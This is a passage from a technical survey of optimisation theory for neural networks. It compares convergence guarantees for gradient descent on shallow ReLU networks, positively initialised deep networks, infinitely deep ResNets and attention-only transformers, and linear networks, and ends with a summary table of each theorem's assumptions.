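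Weight decay accounts for part of this difference. Without it, the process usually has no stationary distribution when the set of solutions is unbounded. Fornasier and colleagues show that under a global PL inequality and suitable bounds on the loss, the process first approaches the solutions exponentially fast and then spreads out along them indefinitely.

### A rate without conditions on the network

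All these convergence theorems need a well-conditioned kernel or a PL inequality. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, assume neither. Their theorem allows any width, depth, data set and initialisation, as long as the activation functions are smooth with bounded slope and the loss is smooth in the outputs. For a network with k layers, the smallest squared gradient norm seen in T steps is of order

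T^(−1/k).

The curvature can grow with the weights, so it has no global bound. Mu and Klabjan instead bound it by a polynomial of degree 2k − 2 in the norm of the weight vector, and shrink the step size accordingly. The loss then falls at every step, and the sum of η‖∇L‖² over all steps is at most 2kL(0). They also show that the weights grow slowly enough to keep the step size at least of order T^(−(k−1)/k). Dividing 2kL(0) by T times this minimum step size gives the rate.

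The rate is slow. With four layers, reducing the guaranteed squared gradient by a factor of 10 takes 10,000 times as many steps. The prescribed steps are also tiny. For four layers and inputs of 3,072 numbers, as in CIFAR-10, the constant in the step size's denominator alone exceeds 6 billion. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan replaced this constant with a tunable number, and the resulting schedule trained faster and more stably than comparable constant step sizes.

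A small gradient does not imply a small loss. If training starts at the all-zero stationary point of a hyperbolic tangent network, for example, the gradient is already zero and the theorem holds trivially, whatever the loss. In one of the paper's experiments, a two-layer network's loss levelled off at a higher value than the loss of deeper networks, while its weights kept growing for 1,000 epochs, apparently towards a stationary point at infinity. The PL inequality rules out such outcomes because it requires the loss to go to zero whenever the gradient does.

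## Exponential convergence without a fixed kernel

Even when the kernel changes, properties of the data, the weights or the loss can keep the decay rate positive throughout training. Proofs that use these properties place restrictions on the data, the architecture or the initial weights that the standard theorem for wide networks does not.

### One active unit for every data point

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, study the two-layer ReLU network under the mean-field scaling (the factor 1/m, with time running m times faster). Instead of bounding the gradient on a ball, they follow one ratio along the path of training:

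P(t) = m‖∇L‖²/L = −(dL/dt)/L.

This PL ratio along the trajectory is 2m times the Rayleigh quotient ρ of the residual. As before, its time average P̄ determines the loss exactly, so the loss decays exponentially if P̄ tends to a positive limit, even if P is temporarily close to zero. Dana and colleagues average the loss over the n points, which slows the flow by a factor of n, so their rates of order 1/n and 1/√n become order 1 and √n here.

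Suppose first that the inputs are perpendicular and have length 1. The incoming weights then contribute a diagonal matrix to the kernel, because xᵢ·xⱼ = 0 for different points. In the faster time, the i-th diagonal entry is

Aᵢ = (1/m) Σ aₖ², summed over the units active on point i.

The output weights can only add to the kernel, so P ≥ 2 minᵢ Aᵢ. If the inputs are not quite perpendicular, the bound becomes P ≥ 2(1 − ε) minᵢ Aᵢ, where ε is the spectral norm of the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ with its diagonal set to zero. So the loss keeps falling as long as every point has an active unit whose output weight is not zero.

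For unit inputs, the theorem requires ε < min|yᵢ|/(√n max|yᵢ|). For random inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, ε is of order √(n/d), so the input dimension d must be of order n². About log n hidden units are then enough.

1. No output weight reaches zero. As in the one-unit network, aₖ² − ‖bₖ‖² stays constant. The theorem assumes asymmetric initial weights, with each |aₖ| larger than ‖bₖ‖, so aₖ keeps its sign and its size stays above a positive number.
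2. Every point starts with a useful unit, meaning one that is active on the point and whose output weight has the same sign as the target. Each unit is useful for a given point with probability ¼, so all m units fail with probability (3/4)^m. For 1,000 points, 41 units reduce the chance that any point lacks a useful unit to below 1 per cent.
3. Every point keeps a useful unit. Suppose yᵢ is positive, and let z be the largest value of bₖ·xᵢ among the units with positive output weights. If the network's output on xᵢ is positive, one of these units must be active, so z is positive. If the output is zero or negative, the error on point i raises z at a speed of at least aₖyᵢ, while the errors on all the other points lower it at a speed of at most aₖε‖r‖. The condition on ε makes the upward push stronger, so z never falls to zero.

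The third step requires ‖r(0)‖ ≤ √n max|yᵢ|. Dana and colleagues state the theorem for any initial scale, but if large initial weights produce large initial outputs, the inputs have to be closer to perpendicular.

The rate comes from the fit itself. The output on point i is an average of terms of size at most |aₖ|‖bₖ‖, which is at most aₖ², so |f(xᵢ)| ≤ Aᵢ. Hence

P(t) ≥ 2(1 − ε) minᵢ |f(xᵢ)|.

A network cannot produce outputs of size 1 with tiny weights, and weights large enough to fit the data also keep the kernel well conditioned. When the targets are ±1 and n is large, the guaranteed long-run convergence rate is close to 2, however much the kernel has changed during training.

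With perpendicular inputs, a width of order log n is also necessary. If a unit is inactive on xᵢ, the errors on the other points cannot change bₖ·xᵢ, so the unit stays inactive there. If all the units start inactive on xᵢ, the output on xᵢ therefore remains zero. Each unit starts inactive on a given point with probability ½, so a network with far fewer than log₂ n units will probably have no active unit on some point.

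### When output weights can change sign

Convergence can fail without the asymmetry in the initial weights. Dana and colleagues construct an example with two perpendicular inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, both active on both inputs at the start. The first target is large and positive, the second target, y₂, is negative and smaller in magnitude, and the output weights start close to zero. Early in training, the error on x₁ dominates and makes both output weights positive. After that, neither unit can produce a negative output at x₂. Gradient flow can lower the output there only by turning both units away from x₂, which it does until both are inactive on that input. The output at x₂ then stays at zero, and the loss never falls below ½y₂².

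The inputs are perpendicular, so early alignment is not the cause. Dana and colleagues point out that PyTorch's default initialisation is very unlikely to satisfy their assumption for every unit. They regard the assumption as sufficient but possibly not necessary.

### Faster rates for perpendicular inputs

With exactly perpendicular inputs, the final rate can be much higher than the guaranteed one, because a unit must have larger weights to fit many points. Suppose one unit fits a group of k points, each with target 1, no other unit is active on them, and the unit starts with |a| = ‖b‖. At an exact fit, a²/m equals √k, and P lies between 2√k and 4√k. For 10,000 points, P is 4 if each point has its own unit, and between 200 and 400 if a single unit fits them all.

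Dana and colleagues prove that groups of intermediate size give every order between 1 and √n. After an initial period, P cannot exceed order √(mn) for perpendicular inputs. They conjecture that ordinary random weights give a rate of order √n. In 500 runs with d = 2,000 and n between 1,000 and 2,000, the measured rates followed this power law closely, but n varied only by a factor of two, which is a narrow range for estimating an exponent.

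At the start of training P is of order 1, so it has to rise. With one unit per group, each group's error stays nearly constant while the unit's weights grow, then drops abruptly. The one-unit network behaves the same way when it starts from small weights. The error drops first in groups with larger targets. The drop takes about 1/log n of the total time, which is a small share only for enormous data sets.

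### How far the data condition can be relaxed

In experiments, training succeeds on far more data than the theorem covers. Dana and colleagues trained 500 networks on n random inputs in d = 100 dimensions, with n between 2,500 and 3,500. Their width formula gives 39 units, or 3,939 parameters, near the middle of this range. Training almost always reached zero loss for n up to 2,900 and almost never for n above 3,100. The theorem requires d to be at least a constant times n², so with a constant of 1 it would cover at most 10 inputs.

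Further runs with 30 units and 10 to 100 dimensions suggest that the threshold grows in proportion to d. Dana and colleagues therefore think a proof for n of order d is feasible but will need new techniques. The present proof handles 2d inputs in one special case, d mutually perpendicular inputs and their negatives, because no unit is active on both x and −x. It fails if the pairs are only approximately opposite.

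Under the theorem's condition, the inputs are nearly perpendicular and so linearly independent, which means a linear model could also fit the data exactly. The theorem therefore shows that gradient flow can succeed despite the network's non-convexity on an easy fitting problem, but it does not explain how networks fit data that linear models cannot.

### Positive weights prevent cancellation

Chatterjee's only assumption about the data is that the inputs are linearly independent, which requires d ≥ n. The network can have any fixed width and depth, but its activation functions must be smooth and strictly increasing, with σ(0) = 0. The first layer's weights and all the biases start at zero, the weights between hidden layers start positive, and the output weights start positive and sufficiently large. Gradient flow then converges exponentially to zero loss, as does gradient descent with small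 enough steps.

The proof uses only the first layer's share of the kernel. Let q_u(x) be the derivative of the output with respect to the weighted sum that enters first-layer unit u. It is a sum over all paths from that unit to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights and activation slopes along it. If XᵀX is the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ, Schur's inequality gives

λ_min(K) ≥ λ_min(XᵀX) Σ_u minᵢ q_u(xᵢ)².

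Linear independence makes the factor λ_min(XᵀX) positive, but the sum could still vanish if the paths cancel. For example, suppose a first-layer unit feeds two later units equally, those units have equal slopes, and their output weights are 1 and −1. Changing the first unit's weights then has no first-order effect on the output. When all the later weights are positive and the activation functions are increasing, every path contributes positively, so the paths cannot cancel.

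The trapping criterion holds if the smallest output weight, A, is large enough. The first layer starts at zero, so the network's initial output is zero and the initial loss is ½‖y‖², whatever the other weights are. In a ball whose radius is half the smallest hidden weight, all the hidden weights stay positive and the bound on λ_min(K) grows like A². Increasing A therefore raises the bound without changing the initial loss or the radius.

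Chizat and co-authors also produced lazy training by raising the output scale while the output starts at zero, and Chatterjee describes the proof as in the same spirit. So the theorem does not assume a fixed kernel, but its condition on A pushes the network towards one. The theorem's main advance is that the width need not grow with the data.

Chatterjee tested the initialisation on small synthetic problems, using networks with two hidden layers of five units, a step size of 0.001 and 4,000 steps. The hidden weights started at 0.5 and the output weights at 1. The loss, averaged over five runs, fell at a steady exponential rate through several orders of magnitude. Networks initialised with standard Gaussian weights did not consistently reach zero training error. They did better with ten units per layer, but were sometimes still noticeably slower than networks initialised with positive weights.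 Larger output weights also sped up training.

The theorem does not cover the main experiment, because its explicit threshold for the output weights always exceeds 1.25 when the hidden weights are 0.5. For the same architecture with ten perpendicular unit inputs and targets of ±1, the threshold is about 75. The experiments show that a positive initialisation can help well below the proven threshold, but they compare positive and random initialisations only on small problems.

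A second theorem covers Gaussian initialisation, where each weight has variance 1 divided by the number of units feeding into it. It guarantees convergence only if every weight after the first layer falls between 2M and 3M, for some M ≥ 1, and the first layer is small enough. In the network with two layers of five units, 30 weights have to fall in that interval, and the probability of this is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The theorem proves that convergence has positive probability, but not that a typical random start converges.

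### Infinitely deep residual networks

If the corrections that a residual network's layers add to their inputs shrink as the number of layers grows, the network approaches a differential equation,

dx/ds = F_s(x), with depth s running from 0 to 1,

where F_s is the correction at depth s. Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024), in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, study this limit. Each F_s is an average over hidden units, as in the 1/m scaling, and there can be finitely or infinitely many of them. A probability distribution describes the weights of the units at each depth.

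The PL argument requires a distance between two such networks. The distance used is the smallest root-mean-square distance the weights must move to turn one network into the other while each unit stays at its depth. This restriction matches ordinary training, which updates each layer's own weights. Gradient flow on the distributions also agrees with ordinary gradient flow when every layer has finitely many units.

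They then prove a PL inequality near suitable initial weights. If each layer has enough features (a finite number can suffice) and the initial loss is small enough, gradient flow converges to a global minimum. Earlier results for this limit showed that training reaches a global minimum if it converges, but did not prove that it converges. The result is local because the loss can have saddle points elsewhere, for example where the features are not varied enough.

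### Transformers and the attention kernel

Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, extend the approach to transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors called tokens, and its attention layers let each token draw on the others. In their model, one attention unit, or head, gives token x the correction

V Σ_y p(y|x) y, with p(y|x) proportional to exp((Qx + q)·y),

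where y runs over the tokens in the sequence. The head thus computes a weighted average of the tokens and multiplies it by the matrix V. Each layer averages over many heads, and the depth is again continuous. The model leaves out the separate fully connected layers of standard transformers.

The kernel condition involves only the derivatives with respect to V. These derivatives contain the weighted averages but not V itself, so the V-part of the kernel resembles the Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ of random features. Let λ₀ be its smallest eigenvalue at initialisation, averaged over depth. For N training sequences and a loss averaged over them, the theorem requires

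L(0) < Cλ₀³/N³,

and it then guarantees that the loss decays at least as fast as exp(−Cλ₀t/N). The constant C depends on the size of the initial weights.

The cube in the condition on the initial loss comes from the trapping argument. Moving the weights a distance R changes the averaged eigenvalue by at most a constant times NR, so the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 on a ball whose radius R is of order λ₀/N. The PL constant μ on this ball is also of order λ₀/N, so the criterion L(0) < μR²/2 requires an initial loss at most of order (λ₀/N)³. Because each layer averages over its heads, extra width does not help, just as it does not under the 1/m scaling, and the initial loss itself has to be small.

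This restriction is severe. With N = 100, λ₀ = 0.1 and C = 1, the initial loss must be below 10⁻⁹. Barboni and colleagues mainly verify the kernel condition for networks that start with V = 0, where each layer adds nothing and the output token therefore equals the input token. For squared error, the root-mean-square distance between inputs and targets must then be below about 0.00004. So the theorem describes the last stage of fitting, or problems where the network's initial outputs are almost correct.

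Barboni and colleagues also prove that the loss converges exponentially if, throughout training, the averaged eigenvalue stays above a positive constant and the weights stay bounded. This result does not require the initial loss to be small. The condition is hard to guarantee in advance, but they suggest checking it numerically during training.

### What makes the attention kernel positive

The V-part of the kernel is positive definite when no linear combination of the weighted averages vanishes for all values of Q and q. To see when this happens, define for each sequence the function

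g(u) = log Σ_y exp(u·y),

up to a constant. Its gradient at u = Qx + q is exactly the weighted average that attention computes. A linear relation among the averages therefore leads, after integration, to a relation among the functions g. Barboni and colleagues prove that the kernel is injective if the functions g for the different sequences are linearly independent, even after adding any affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. If all the sequences share at least two distinct tokens, this condition is also necessary. The proof assumes that the initial heads cover every value of q and a neighbourhood of zero for Q.

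Affine functions matter because attention cannot distinguish some sequences. If a sequence contains only one token, g is affine and every head returns that token. If one sequence is a shifted copy of another, their functions g differ by a linear function, so the functions are not independent in the required sense.

For finite sequences, it is enough that no difference between two tokens in one sequence equals a difference between two tokens in another. This holds with probability 1 if the tokens are independent draws from a distribution with a density. Having different tokens is not enough, because if a third sequence contains every sum of a token from the first and a token from the second, its g is the sum of the g's of the first two.

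Text is less likely than random vectors to meet this sufficient condition because sequences often share words. Two sequences that contain the same two token vectors violate it, although their functions g may still be independent. The proof also gives no lower bound on λ₀, so λ₀ may be positive but too small to be useful. With infinitely many distinct tokens in a bounded region, some are arbitrarily close together and λ₀ is zero. The exponential bound therefore needs finitely many tokens, even though Barboni and colleagues also prove injectivity for some continuous distributions.

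### Independent features under the maximal-update scaling

Chen and colleagues' 2025 theorem on the maximal-update scaling does not require a small initial loss, but its conclusion is weaker. They prove that in infinitely wide networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the features of the training points move substantially but remain linearly independent. Therefore, if training converges, the limit is a global minimum.

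The last step uses only the output weights. Let Φ hold the last hidden layer's features, one row per training point, and let g be the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. At a stationary point, the gradient for the output weights is zero, so Φᵀg = 0. If the rows of Φ are linearly independent, g must be zero, and the outputs therefore minimise any convex loss, such as squared error.

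This argument needs independence at the limit itself. Independence at every finite time is not enough, since the one-unit network started from (1, −1) fails even though its kernel reaches zero only in the limit.

The theorem gives no rate and does not prove that training converges. An exponential rate would require a positive lower bound on λ_min(ΦΦᵀ) throughout training. This eigenvalue stayed away from zero in the CIFAR-10 measurements described earlier, which makes such a bound plausible for those runs but does not prove it. The theory also takes the width to infinity before the training time, so it does not directly cover a network of fixed width trained until it converges.

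### Linear networks with general losses

For linear networks, the PL constant has an explicit formula, which works for losses other than squared error. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by the matrix AB, where B holds the incoming weights and A the output weights. Write the loss as ℓ(AB) and let G be the gradient of ℓ with respect to the product. The chain rule gives

‖∇L‖² = ‖GBᵀ‖² + ‖AᵀG‖² ≥ (λ_min(AAᵀ) + λ_min(BᵀB))‖G‖².

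If ℓ satisfies the PL inequality with constant ν as a function of the product, the network satisfies it at its current weights with

μ = ν(λ_min(AAᵀ) + λ_min(BᵀB)).

For the one-unit network with squared error, this is the familiar kernel a² + b². The formula concerns the excess loss, so it doesn't require a perfect linear fit or a width that grows with the number of data points.

Either of two conditions can keep μ positive while the weights move. The first is a large enough imbalance AᵀA − BBᵀ, which gradient flow preserves for any loss and which prevents the two eigenvalues from vanishing together. The second is an initial loss below the loss at every product that lacks full rank. The product then keeps full rank, so at least one of the two eigenvalues stays positive. These are the matrix forms of the one-unit network's imbalance and margin conditions.

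In 2025, Xu and co-authors proved a version for gradient descent with finite steps. The PL constant and the curvature that limits the step size both depend on the current weights, so neither has a useful global bound. Xu and co-authors bounded both in terms of the initial weights and the current loss, and derived exponential convergence for networks of finite width. The loss must still satisfy a PL inequality as a function of the product, which excludes the logistic loss on separable data.

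### The assumptions side by side

The table lists the main requirements of each theorem. In the transformer row, N is the number of training sequences.

| Result | Data | Network | Initial weights | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | nearly perpendicular inputs; d of order n² if random | two-layer ReLU, order log n units | each output weight larger than its unit's incoming weight vector | exponential convergence to zero loss |
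| Chatterjee | linearly independent inputs, so d ≥ n | any fixed width and depth, smooth increasing activations | first layer zero, hidden weights positive, output weights large | exponential convergence to zero loss |
| Barboni and colleagues, residual networks | bounded data | infinite depth, sufficiently many features per layer | suitable features, small initial loss | convergence to a global minimum |
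| Barboni and colleagues, transformers | finitely many tokens, independent functions g | infinite depth, attention layers only | positive λ₀, initial loss below order (λ₀/N)³ | exponential convergence at a rate of order λ₀/N |
| Chen and colleagues | finite training set | infinite width, maximal-update scaling | random | any limit of training is a global minimum; no rate |
| Xu and co-authors | loss satisfies PL as a function of the product AB | two-layer linear, finite width | sufficient imbalance or margin | exponential convergence to the best linear fit |
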